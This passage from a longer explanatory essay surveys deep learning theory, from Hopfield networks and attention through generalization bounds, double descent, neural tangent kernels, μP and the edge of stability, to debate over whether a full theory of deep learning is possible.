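Their smallest example has three units and four patterns. The first two units are inputs, and the third should be +1 if the inputs differ and −1 if they are the same. Programmers call this operation XOR. The patterns are the four correct combinations:

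(−1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, +1), (+1, +1, −1)

When both inputs are +1, the correct value for the third unit is −1. That value gives overlaps of −1, −1, −1 and 3 with the four patterns, while +1 gives −3, 1, 1 and 1. The squares add up to 12 in both cases, so the old energy is the same for the correct and wrong answers. The cubes add up to 24 for the correct answer and −24 for the wrong one. A larger sum means a lower energy, so the unit settles on −1.

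Researchers are still trying to raise the capacity, for example in *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (2026). With an exponential function in place of a power, 1,000 units can hold 2⁵⁰⁰ patterns, but the amount of damage the network can repair shrinks towards zero. A capacity figure therefore means little without a measure of how much damage the network can repair.

### The link to attention

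Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network whose central operation is attention. In the sentence "Maria put the soup on the stove and stirred it", the network needs information from "soup" to process "it". The network computes a list of numbers called a query for "it" and a list called a key for each of the other words, and scores how well each key matches the query. Suppose the scores are 4 for "soup", 1 for "stove" and 0 for "Maria", leaving out the other words. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and converts the results into shares of 94%, 5% and 2%, after rounding. The output is a weighted average in which "soup" counts for 94%.

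Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, found the same operation in a Hopfield network with an exponential energy and units that can take any value. The keys, arranged as the columns of a table X, are the stored patterns. The query ξ is the damaged pattern, and one update is

new ξ = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

Here Xᵀξ is the list of scores and β sets how strongly the best match dominates. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that these updates, too, always move towards lower energy, and that the number of patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the length of the lists. If the patterns differ enough from one another, a single update usually retrieves the right one.

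If β is low or the patterns are similar, the update produces a blend. With the scores above and β = 0.1, the shares are 41%, 31% and 28%. Ramsauer and colleagues used this to describe trained transformers. In the first layers, attention mostly averages over all the words, and in higher layers it averages over smaller groups of them. A blend of several patterns is a mistake in a memory, but it may well be necessary in a language model, because the meaning of a word often depends on several others.

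Others have built on the link. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) treats ordinary attention as a special case of a more general Hopfield network and derives a new kind of attention layer from that network. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) extends the idea of falling energy to the other main part of a transformer layer. According to the paper, however, part of this wider picture has no clear connection to memory, and its capacity limits are unknown.

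### Why the formula does not explain a trained transformer

According to *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024), the two formulas match exactly only when there is a single attention unit and the tables of weights that produce the queries and keys leave their inputs unchanged. In a real transformer, training sets those weights, and they determine which words match which. The formula describes what happens once the network has scored "soup" at 4 and "stove" at 1, but it doesn't explain why "soup" gets the higher score.

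A transformer trained on chess games and one trained on recipes use the same attention formula, so the formula can't explain why one generates chess moves and the other generates recipes.

Physicists could calculate the behaviour of the 1982 network because they knew how its weights were set and what kind of patterns it stored. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) presents a method that needs no training and comes with mathematical guarantees, but acknowledges that it works only for a fixed set of stored patterns. In a language model's attention layers, the stored patterns change with every text. The weights that produce them come from gradient descent, not Hebb's rule, and are trained on trillions of words of text whose structure nobody has described mathematically. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), which compares artificial networks with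 brains, accepts that such a layer computes in a way similar to biological memory, but finds no similarity in how it learns when backpropagation trains the whole network.

Krotov and Hopfield ran into the same difficulty on a small scale when they used their network to recognize handwritten digits. They let backpropagation find 2,000 patterns that gave the fewest errors, instead of storing examples with a rule. They argued from the shape of the energy that a low power would give patterns representing parts of digits, while a high power would give patterns resembling whole digits, and the trained networks matched this. But they had to print the individual patterns as pictures to see what they were. They also had to measure the error rate, which was about 1.6% with squares and somewhat lower with cubes.

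Bialek considers large language models "very far" from the Hopfield model. Theorists have since solved some simple models in which training sets the weights, but in these as well they usually choose data whose structure they know.

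## Why older learning theory does not explain deep networks

Statisticians, unlike the physicists who studied the Hopfield network, wanted a guarantee that holds for any data. They developed most of the resulting theory, statistical learning theory, from the 1970s on, and it works well for small models. For a deep network, the classical version of the guarantee is usually too weak to be informative.

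### The classical guarantee

A network's training error is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong. Its true error is the share it would get wrong among all the examples it could be given. Engineers estimate true error with test data held out from training. The theory puts an upper limit on the gap between the two errors, assuming that training and new examples are drawn at random from the same source.

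If someone writes down a rule before looking at the data, testing the rule on that data is like taking an opinion poll. With 10,000 examples, chance will rarely shift the result by more than a percentage point. But training chooses a rule after looking at the data, so a good result on the same data is weaker evidence that the rule works. Suppose 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses. On average, about one of them will get all ten right, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the next ten correctly.

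The limit on the gap therefore has to grow with the variety of rules that the system could have produced, which statisticians call its capacity. One measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the system can divide into two groups in every possible way. A straight line can do this for three dots on a sheet of paper but never for four, so its VC dimension is 3. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee is

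gap ≤ √(*d*/*n*)

where *d* is the capacity and *n* is the number of training examples. With a capacity of 100 and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most about 10 percentage points. With a million examples, it is at most about one point. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain, this result justified a standard piece of advice: use a simple model, or accept some training errors in exchange for simplicity.

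A neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights. If we use the number of weights as a rough value for *d*, the formula gives √33, or about 5.7, for a network with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training examples. This limits the gap to about 570 percentage points, which is uninformative because error rates cannot exceed 100%. Lowering the limit to 10 points would require about 165 million examples.

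A network can do well even when its guarantee is empty, but many statisticians expected such networks to do badly. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". One natural way to rescue the theory was to suppose that gradient descent can reach only a small, simple subset of the functions that the architecture allows, which would make the network's real capacity much lower than its number of weights suggests.

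### Networks that memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They first trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on the real labels. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same architecture with the same settings.

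| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 85.75% | 14 points |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% | 90 points |

The network memorized 50,000 random labels in only slightly more time than it took to learn the real ones. Its test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing among the ten categories. A larger network, trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs with random labels from 1,000 categories, matched 95% of those labels.

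Both CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture, number of weights and training procedure. An explanation based only on these must give the same limit on the gap for both runs, and that limit must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels. It therefore can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with real labels. This rules out explanations based on the VC dimension or on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Uniform stability, which measures how much one training example can affect the result, also fails because it doesn't depend on the labels either.

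Zhang and colleagues also tested regularization, techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Regularization helped, but it isn't the main reason the networks generalize. With two such techniques, test accuracy on the real labels was 89.05%, compared with 85.75% without them. On ImageNet the difference was larger, 78% against 60%, but even 60% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

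The experiment does not rule out explanations that take into account the data or the particular network that training found. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned whatever pattern remained and memorized the exceptions.

### Double descent

According to the textbooks, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, because a model that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large fits noise in the training data. Belkin and colleagues found that test error rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit every training example, and then falls again, often to below the bottom of the U. They named this double descent, though others had seen it decades earlier.

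In one experiment, researchers trained simple two-layer networks of different sizes on 10,000 handwritten digits, adjusting only the weights of the last layer. Error on new digits peaked at 10,000 adjustable weights, where the network was useless for recognizing them. With more weights, the networks became more accurate than any with fewer than 10,000.

A model with one training example shows why the peak occurs. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the first feature is 0.1 and the correct answer is 1. A model that uses only this feature has to set its weight to 10. If the data wrongly gives the answer as 1.2, the weight becomes 12. On a new example whose first feature is 1, the error of 0.2 in the data changes the output by 2, from 10 to 12.

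If we add a second feature that is 1 in the training example, many pairs of weights fit it, including (10, 0) and (0, 1). Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so if both weights start at zero, they end at about 0.1 and 0.99. On a new example with both features equal to 1, the same labelling error changes the output by about 0.2 instead of 2.

At the threshold, only one set of weights fits the data, however extreme those weights must be. Beyond it, many sets fit, and in linear models like this one, gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest weights. Belkin and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted curves to ten points. Increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the overall size of the weights from about 695 to about 159 and made a wildly swinging curve much smoother.

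In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the effect in modern image networks and in transformers. It was strongest when they deliberately mislabelled some of the training data. They defined a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly, and found that test error peaks when this number is close to the number of training examples. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single run. More data can also raise test error, by moving the peak closer to the size of the model. Some of their translation models did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000.

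Double descent matters less in practice than its fame suggests. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and that ordinary regularization tends to remove it. Large language models may not even have enough parameters to be past the interpolation threshold. Kimi K2, for example, trained on about 15 tokens per parameter.

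The number of parameters may also be a poor measure of complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measures complexity by the function a network applies to new examples, and finds that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions. By that measure, the old U-shaped curve may well be right. But Nakkiran and colleagues considered the mechanism in deep networks an open question, because the argument about small weights is proved only for simpler models.

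### Why gradient descent doesn't get stuck

A network has to fit its training data before it can generalize, so a theory has to explain both. Training a deep network can get stuck at poor solutions, much as a Hopfield network can settle into a mixture of memories instead of a single one.

The loss of the one-weight network from the beginning, (6 − 2*w*)², is a simple bowl, and gradient descent with a small enough learning rate always reaches the bottom. If the network instead has two weights in a row, so that it multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, the loss becomes (6 − 2*ab*)². This loss is zero at (*a*, *b*) = (1, 3) and at (−1, −3), but halfway between them, at (0, 0), it is 36. The slope at (0, 0) is zero, so gradient descent would not move if it started exactly there. But (0, 0) is a saddle point, because raising both weights together lowers the loss, and almost any random start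 avoids it.

Activation functions can cause training to get stuck. Suppose a one-weight network turns negative outputs into zero, and *w* starts at −1. The output stays at zero when *w* changes slightly, so the slope is zero and training never changes *w*. A large network is not guaranteed to avoid such points. Blum and Rivest showed in 1988 that training networks is hard in theory, as *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

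One reason it usually works may be the number of weights. A point with zero slope is a trap only if the loss curves upward in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, only about one such point in a million would be a trap in a network with 20 weights, and larger networks would have practically none. The directions in a real network are not independent, but physicists reached a similar conclusion by comparing the loss to the energy of a spin glass. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews this work, along with the discovery that paths of almost zero loss connect the solutions found by separate training runs.

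*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that gradient descent brings the training loss to zero if the network is wide enough. In such a network each weight barely has to change, which makes the equations of training nearly linear. But the required width grows with the fourth power of the number of examples. For 50,000 examples, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ neurons per layer, even without the other factors in the formula. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) reduced the requirement to a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of examples.

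Traps do exist in networks with no spare weights. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) studied small networks that learn to imitate another network with 17 neurons. Across 10,000 random starts, a learner with 17 neurons often got stuck. Some of its neurons pointed the wrong way, and the others compensated so well that the slope of the loss was zero. With 19 neurons, nearly all the runs reached a loss close to zero.

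Extra size therefore helps with training, but easier training can't explain why networks generalize. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that gradient descent also easily fit random labels, and the resulting networks had learned nothing useful.

### Wilson's reply

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that generalization never needed rethinking. In his view, theorists paid too much attention to what a model could fit and too little to which fits it is biased toward. He demonstrates this with a polynomial, a sum of powers of *x*, that goes up to the 150th power and has a penalty on each term that grows with its power. If the data lie on a straight line, the model fits a straight line, which avoids the larger penalties on higher powers. If the data are pure noise, it uses the higher powers and fits the noise perfectly. A polynomial, which is well understood,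 can therefore behave as the CIFAR-10 network did.

Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. It rules nothing out, but among the functions that fit the data it favours simple ones. He also shows that an older theorem can turn this preference into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

Here *P* is a weight that the statistician gives to each possible network before seeing the data, and the weights add up to no more than 1. The formula now depends on the weight of the network that training found instead of the capacity of the whole class. In the coin example, ten correct guesses would be much more impressive from someone you had singled out beforehand.

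One way to set the weights is to favour networks that compress into a small file. Each additional bit roughly halves *P*. Suppose a network trained on the 50,000 real labels compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. If we allow a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the gap is at most about 24 points.

A network that has memorized the random labels can't be that small. Anyone with the photographs could recover all 50,000 labels from the network, and recording that many random choices among ten categories takes about 166,000 bits. The formula then gives a limit of more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Unlike the VC dimension, this measure distinguishes between the two runs.

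Such guarantees exist for real networks. Wilson cites a result for a network with millions of parameters, whose error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6% with at least 95% probability. The result uses PAC-Bayes, a related method that saves bits by considering a range of good networks instead of a single one. Researchers have also obtained meaningful guarantees for language models with billions of parameters. The same approach explains the second descent, since larger networks can fit the data equally well and still compress to smaller files.

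### Where the preference comes from

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that Wilson's explanation depends on an assumption about the data. A compressed network's size depends on the compression method, and the guarantee is strong only if networks that fit real data happen to be small under the method chosen. The guarantee itself still holds. Anyone who fixes the method in advance can compress the network, check its size and calculate the limit. But the objection is a good reason not to treat the calculation as a full explanation. The calculation shows that a simple network that fits its data will generalize, but not why real photographs allow a simple fit or why training finds one.

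It is not clear what "simple" should mean. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model to handwritten digits and got an error of 1.2%, with weights of overall size 220. When they preprocessed the images, the error fell to 0.6%, but the overall size of the weights rose to 390. Small weights help to explain double descent, but here the model with larger weights was more accurate.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the preference for simple solutions comes from gradient descent. Gradient descent does produce this preference in linear models, as the example with two features shows, but Wilson doubts that it plays a major role in deep networks. He cites experiments in which researchers repeatedly chose all the parameters at random until they found a network with a low loss. These networks generalized about as well as ones trained by gradient descent. He suggests that simple solutions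 take up far more of the space of possible parameters than bad ones do, so almost any search will find them. He says researchers are still at an early stage in understanding why larger networks have a stronger preference for simplicity.

Even a complete answer in the form of these guarantees would not give Hopfield what he wanted. A compression bound requires a trained network, so engineers can't use it to foresee problems before training, as they could with the capacity limit of his 1982 network. It also limits only the average error, so a network could meet it and still mislabel every photograph of a white cat in the snow if such photographs are rare.

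Nguyen (2026) says in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that theory still predicts so little because the mathematics of the networks is very complicated and real data do not satisfy the clean assumptions that proofs need. According to Simon and colleagues, many theorists have responded by studying the training process itself instead of looking for guarantees that hold for any data. They often use models simple enough to solve exactly, and they test their predictions by experiment.

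## What a theory of deep learning would have to do, and what exists

In April 2026, fourteen of these theorists, Simon and colleagues, argued in detail that a theory of deep learning is on its way, though they do not claim to have one yet. They point to solved problems that each cover one part of training, and argue that these belong to a single theory. Several of them did the work they cite, so the evidence needs to be examined closely, however confident they are.

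### Seven requirements

They want the theory to be:

1. Fundamental. It starts from the rules of training. Theorists may make convenient assumptions about the weights for a while, but must eventually derive them from those rules.
2. Mathematical. It makes exact statements about quantities.
3. Predictive. Anyone can check its claims with simple experiments.
4. Comprehensive. One account covers the course of training, the activity inside the network and the final weights.
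5. Intuitive. People who learn it find deep learning less mysterious.
6. Useful. It reduces trial and error, helps engineers choose training data and gives safety research a firm foundation.
7. Humble. It states where it stops working.

The theory of the 1982 Hopfield network meets most of these requirements, so the list is not unreasonably demanding. It does not require a theory to predict what a particular network will do in a particular situation. Simon and colleagues deliberately leave out that much detail, because a theory that included it would be as complicated as the networks it describes and of little use.

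They believe the obstacle to such a theory is "not opacity, but complexity". A biologist has to work out the rules that govern a cell from observations, whereas the rules of training are written in the code. Nguyen, who is outside this group, similarly argues that because a neural network is software, its mathematical description matches it exactly, and the difficulty of understanding that description is what limits prediction.

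Researchers can examine everything in a network they train themselves, but outsiders usually can't see the training data for the most powerful commercial models or record their training runs.

### Deep linear networks

A deep network without activation functions is called a deep linear network. It can compute no more than a single linear layer can, but training it is still complicated because the layers' weights multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found formulas for the whole course of training.

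They split the task into modes. A mode is a pattern that links inputs to outputs independently of the other patterns, and its strength *s* measures how strongly it appears in the training data. One experiment used 32 items with 1,000 properties each, generated from a branching tree so that items on nearby branches shared many properties. If the items were living things, a strong mode might separate plants from animals, and a weak one robins from canaries.

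For each mode, the network behaves like one with two weights in a row, *a* and *b*. Their product *u* = *ab* is the amount of the mode that the network has learned, and training moves it toward *s*. Gradient descent changes *a* in proportion to *b*(*s* − *u*) and *b* in proportion to *a*(*s* − *u*). If the two weights start out equal, the product follows

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

where *t* counts steps and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The factor *s* − *u* slows learning near the end, when little error remains. The factor *u* slows it at the start, because the slope for each weight depends on the size of the other, and both are small. This is the effect of the saddle point at (0, 0).

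Starting from a small value *u*₀, a mode reaches half its final strength at

*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln((*s* − *u*₀)/*u*₀)

Suppose a task has one mode of strength 4 and another of strength 1, and both start at 0.01. The strong mode is half learned at (τ/8) ln 399, or about 0.75τ. The weak one takes (τ/2) ln 99, or about 2.3τ. With a learning rate of 0.001, τ is 1,000 steps:

| Steps | Strong mode (final value 4) | Weak mode (final value 1) |
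|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 750 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.07 |
| 1,500 | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| 2,300 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 4.0 | 0.97 |

The network therefore learns the stronger pattern first, and its loss falls in two stages with a pause between them. This is one source of the preference for simple solutions, at least in linear networks. If an engineer stops training at 1,500 steps, the network has learned the strong pattern but very little of the weak one. Stopping then helps if the weak pattern is a fluke in the training data, but not if it is real, though rare.

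The formula strictly applies only to specially prepared starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. Saxe and colleagues found that it was also a good approximation in simulations that began from small random weights, both for linear networks and for one network with an activation function. They also predicted that adding layers would eventually stop increasing the number of training steps, provided the modes did not start out too weak. Linear networks with 3 to 100 layers, trained on handwritten digits, behaved this way. But with one popular type of random starting weights, deeper networks took longer to train. The theory led them to a different type of random starting weights, which rotate the signal at each layer without stretching it and avoid the delay.

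A linear network can't learn even XOR, however many layers it has. Saxe and colleagues warned that the good match with the nonlinear network probably depended on the task. They expected their solutions to hold early in training, when some networks with activation functions are still nearly linear, and to fail later.

### Infinitely wide networks

Physicists often simplify a system by treating it as infinitely large. The ideal gas law assumes an infinite number of particles but works well for the air in a balloon. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied neural networks of infinite width, meaning infinitely many neurons in each layer.

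They followed the network's outputs instead of its weights. A training step on one example also changes the outputs for other inputs, and the neural tangent kernel measures by how much. For two inputs *x* and *x*′, it is

K(*x*, *x*′) = the sum over all weights of (slope of the output at *x*) × (slope of the output at *x*′)

In the network that multiplies its input by a single weight, the slope of the output is the input, so K(2, 2) is 4 and K(3, 2) is 6. The first training step, on the input 2, raised *w* from 1 to 1.8. The output for 2 rose by 1.6 and the output for 3 by 2.4, the same ratio as 4 to 6.

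If the kernel stays constant, the errors on the training examples split into independent parts that each shrink at a steady rate, and theorists can calculate the network's final outputs from the kernel and the data. The kernel changes during training in most networks, but Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant in an infinitely wide network with the usual kind of starting weights.

A toy network shows why. It has *n* pairs of weights and multiplies its input by

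(*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *aₙbₙ*)/√*n*

Each weight starts at +1 or −1, with the signs arranged so that the sum, and therefore the multiplier, is zero. Training has to raise the multiplier to 3. With 10,000 pairs, each weight needs to change by only about 1.5%, because so many small changes add up, and the kernel changes by less than 0.1%. If we divide by *n* instead of √*n*, half of the weights grow to about 2.5 times their starting size, the others shrink to about 0.4 times, and the kernel more than triples. These figures are the same for any number of pairs.

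### Lazy and rich training

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the name "lazy training" for training in which the weights hardly move. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that represents something about the input. A lazy network keeps the features that its random starting weights gave it, and training only changes how the network combines them. In "rich" training, the features themselves change.

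In one of their experiments, small networks learned to imitate another network with three neurons. The learners' neurons turned toward the directions of those three when the starting weights were small, but barely moved when the weights were large, which is lazy training. The networks fitted their training examples in both cases, but the lazy ones did worse on new examples. Almost any network, wide or not, becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and engineers multiply that output by a large enough number.

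The infinite-width theory describes lazy networks very well. When Jacot and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, those with 10,000 neurons per layer followed the predicted path more closely than those with 100 or 1,000. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) calculated that an infinitely wide image network would classify 77% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, about five or six percentage points less than an ordinary network of the same design trained without the usual refinements.

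Chizat and colleagues got a much larger gap when they forced two standard image networks to be lazy:

| Network | Ordinary training, test accuracy | Lazy training, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% |

Slow training explains part of this gap. The lazy networks got only 61% and 55% of their *training* examples right, although a lazy network with enough weights should eventually fit them all. Arora and colleagues' design largely avoids this problem. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) reports similarly mixed results, with good agreement for one wide network until late in training and poor agreement for others.

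Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training for a finished language model, is nearly lazy. When a network learns from scratch, lazy theory tends to overestimate how many examples it needs, because the theory leaves out feature learning. Theorists have also defined an infinite-width limit for rich training, essentially by dividing by *n* instead of √*n*, but they have solved its equations only in special cases. They therefore understand lazy training better, although rich training usually works better.

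### Settings that carry over to larger networks

The difference between *n* and √*n* also matters to engineers, who have to choose the learning rate and other settings before training begins. They can try many learning rates on a small model but not on one that costs millions of dollars to train. Under the usual conventions, the best rate for the small model is wrong for the large one. When Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened a simple image network from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer in *Tensor Programs V*, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold. At the small network's best rate, the largest network did very badly.

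The reason resembles the interference calculation for Hopfield's memory. Before training, the weights are random, so the contributions of 10,000 neurons to a neuron in the next layer partly cancel and add up to only about 100 times a typical contribution. But the changes from a training step tend to push in the same direction, so they can add up to 10,000 times a typical change. A step size that works for a narrow network is therefore too big for a wide one.

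The maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for this with rules for each layer's starting weights and learning rate. The rules are meant to make a training step have about the same effect on every layer at any width, while keeping training rich. With Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, the learning rate for the weights between hidden layers must be inversely proportional to the width. If 0.01 is best with 256 neurons per layer, the rate for these weights should be about 0.0003 with 8,192.

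Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for a version of GPT-3 of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. They also copied settings from a model with 13 million parameters to one with 350 million. In *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026), a study of new language-model designs, the best learning rate for a model with half a million parameters was also the best for larger models.

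The method's inventors stated its limits clearly. The theory covers only width. Settings also carried over to deeper networks and longer training, but only experiments on transformers support this. Settings that control regularization do not carry over, and the method may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets.

One of those regularization settings is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. For the rest of training, weight decay keeps the size of the changes steady across widths, and μP mainly acts like a warm-up period with a lower learning rate. A modified warm-up can largely replace it. The theory led to a useful recipe that apparently works partly for a different reason than the theory gives. A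 correct prediction is therefore weaker evidence for a theory than it may seem, and researchers also have to test the steps that lead from the theory to the prediction.

Hopfield worried that knowledge of a simple system might not carry over to the full version. Some of it can, because μP lets engineers find a good learning rate on a small network and use it to train a larger one. But knowing the learning rate doesn't help them predict how the larger network will behave.

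### The edge of stability

The largest learning rate that works depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes. In the one-weight example, the loss (6 − 2*w*)² has a curvature of 8. Each step multiplies the distance to the right answer by 1 − 8η, where η is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.05, this factor is 0.6 and the distance shrinks. At 0.3, it is −1.4, so each step overshoots the right answer and lands farther from it than before. Training becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η.

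In a large network the curvature differs from one direction to another, and researchers call the largest value the sharpness. Simon and colleagues describe 2021 experiments in which Jeremy Cohen, one of their co-authors, and others trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10. The sharpness rose to 2/η, which is 100 for a learning rate of 0.02, and then hovered at or slightly above that value. Training continued at this "edge of stability", although by the simple calculation it should have been about to break down.

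The network with two weights in a row shows how this is possible. Its loss, (6 − 2*ab*)², is zero wherever *ab* = 3, so the solutions form a curve. The sharpness on this curve is 8(*a*² + *b*²), which is 80 at (1, 3) and 48 where both weights are about 1.73. With a learning rate of 0.03, the limit is about 67, so gradient descent can't settle at (1, 3). If it starts at (1, 3.01), it jumps back and forth across the curve in growing swings, which also move it along the curve toward more equal weights. After a few dozen steps it settles near (1.27, 2.36), where the sharpness is about 57.

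The movement along the curve happens because the steps have a finite size. Saxe and colleagues showed that *a*² − *b*² would never change if the steps were infinitely small. Each real step brings *a*² and *b*² slightly closer together, and larger swings bring them together faster.

Nothing in this toy network pushes the sharpness up again. In larger networks it tends to keep rising, but the swings counteract the rise and hold it near 2/η. Alex Damian and colleagues derived this balance mathematically in 2022. In 2025 Cohen and others showed that the whole path of training in realistic networks closely follows a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature. This result is probably the best match between theory and experiment in ordinary, nonlinear networks.

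The match holds for training that uses all the examples at every step. Engineers normally use a small random batch for each step, and theorists have not yet fully extended the result to this case. They can't explain quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. They also don't know how it affects which features a network learns, or why flatter solutions sometimes generalize better.

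### Singular learning theory

A rival approach starts from probability instead of the steps of training. The statistician Sumio Watanabe set out singular learning theory in a 2009 book. It deals with models in which many parameter settings give the same function. For example, if a model depends only on the product *ab*, every setting with *ab* = 3 gives the same function. The theory uses Bayesian methods to judge which settings are most plausible given the data, taking into account how much of the parameter space each kind of solution occupies.

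For a large number of examples *n*, the theory ranks solutions by approximately

*n*L + λ ln *n*

where L is the average loss per example and λ, the learning coefficient, is smaller for solutions with more room around them. The lowest total wins. Suppose a crude solution has a loss that is 0.01 higher than an accurate one, but a λ that is lower by 10. With 1,000 examples, the crude solution adds 10 to the total through its loss and saves 69 through its λ, so it wins. With 20,000 examples it adds 200 and saves 99, so it loses. The switch comes at about 9,100 examples, and it is sudden. Physicists call such a change a phase transition.

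This gives a precise form to Wilson's suggestion that simple solutions take up more of the parameter space. Researchers in developmental interpretability apply the theory to neural networks and try to understand training as a series of phase transitions. But the theory describes a Bayesian procedure, while gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point, so a network might never get near the solution with the lowest total.

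Simon and colleagues think these researchers are working toward the same goal with different tools. The two approaches could well agree, since deep linear networks also learn in sudden stages, but they explain the stages differently. In deep linear networks, a weak pattern takes time to grow from small weights. In the other approach, additional data make a more complicated solution worthwhile.

### Is a theory possible?

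Researchers have studied artificial neurons mathematically since the mid-twentieth century, so a sceptic might reasonably expect them to have found a theory by now. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has worked well only recently, which gives theorists new systems to experiment on, and that people from many more fields have joined the search. They add that major sciences usually took several decades to develop.

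The point about experiments is good, because nobody could have discovered the edge of stability without training real networks and measuring them. The other two are weaker. More researchers will find a theory sooner only if one exists, and people have also spent decades on questions that turned out to have no simple answer. The results since 2013 are a better argument than the history of other sciences, because in each of the four cases above, theorists calculated something about training that experiments at least partly confirmed.

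Another objection is that the models theorists can solve are far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that it will take a long time to build up to language models. For now they hope for "local theories" of single parts, such as μP and methods that use the tangent kernel to trace an output back to the training examples behind it. This reply works if the aim is better engineering, but it does not address Hopfield's worry about properties that appear only when all the parts interact. Separate theories could miss those properties even if each is correct for its own part.

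Critics also say that a model's high-level behaviour, such as its goals, is what matters, and that equations for weights don't describe it. Simon and colleagues largely concede this. They compare their own work to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal mechanisms) to biology, and the study of goals and personality to psychology. They expect people to need all three, and they place their theory furthest from psychology, with interpretability linking the two. The comparison is sensible, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about predicting deception.

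The hardest objection is that we need a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels supports this, since only the labels differed between the runs. So does Simon and colleagues' report that two image generators with very different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Much of what a network learns evidently comes from the data, so a theory that leaves out the structure of the data can't predict it.

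They answer that they need both theories, and they count the data as part of their project. Some of its structure is already known. Word frequencies follow similar statistical laws in many languages, and both images and text consist of parts built from smaller parts. They suspect that a network's learning depends on a small number of such statistics, but they list finding them as an open problem. Identifying these statistics is also the main step missing from an explanation of scaling laws, the regular way loss falls as models grow.

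This reply describes a plan that has yet to produce a result. Deep linear networks show what carrying it out would require. Saxe and colleagues could predict which pattern the network would learn first because they could calculate the strength of every pattern in their 32 items. Nobody can yet calculate these strengths for the trillions of words used to train a language model. Nguyen observes that predictions in deep learning rarely hold beyond closely related settings, whereas the gravity measured on the ground also explains the Moon's orbit. Theorists will probably not make predictions that apply so widely until they can describe real data well enough to use the description in calculations.

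## What can be predicted about a larger model before it is trained

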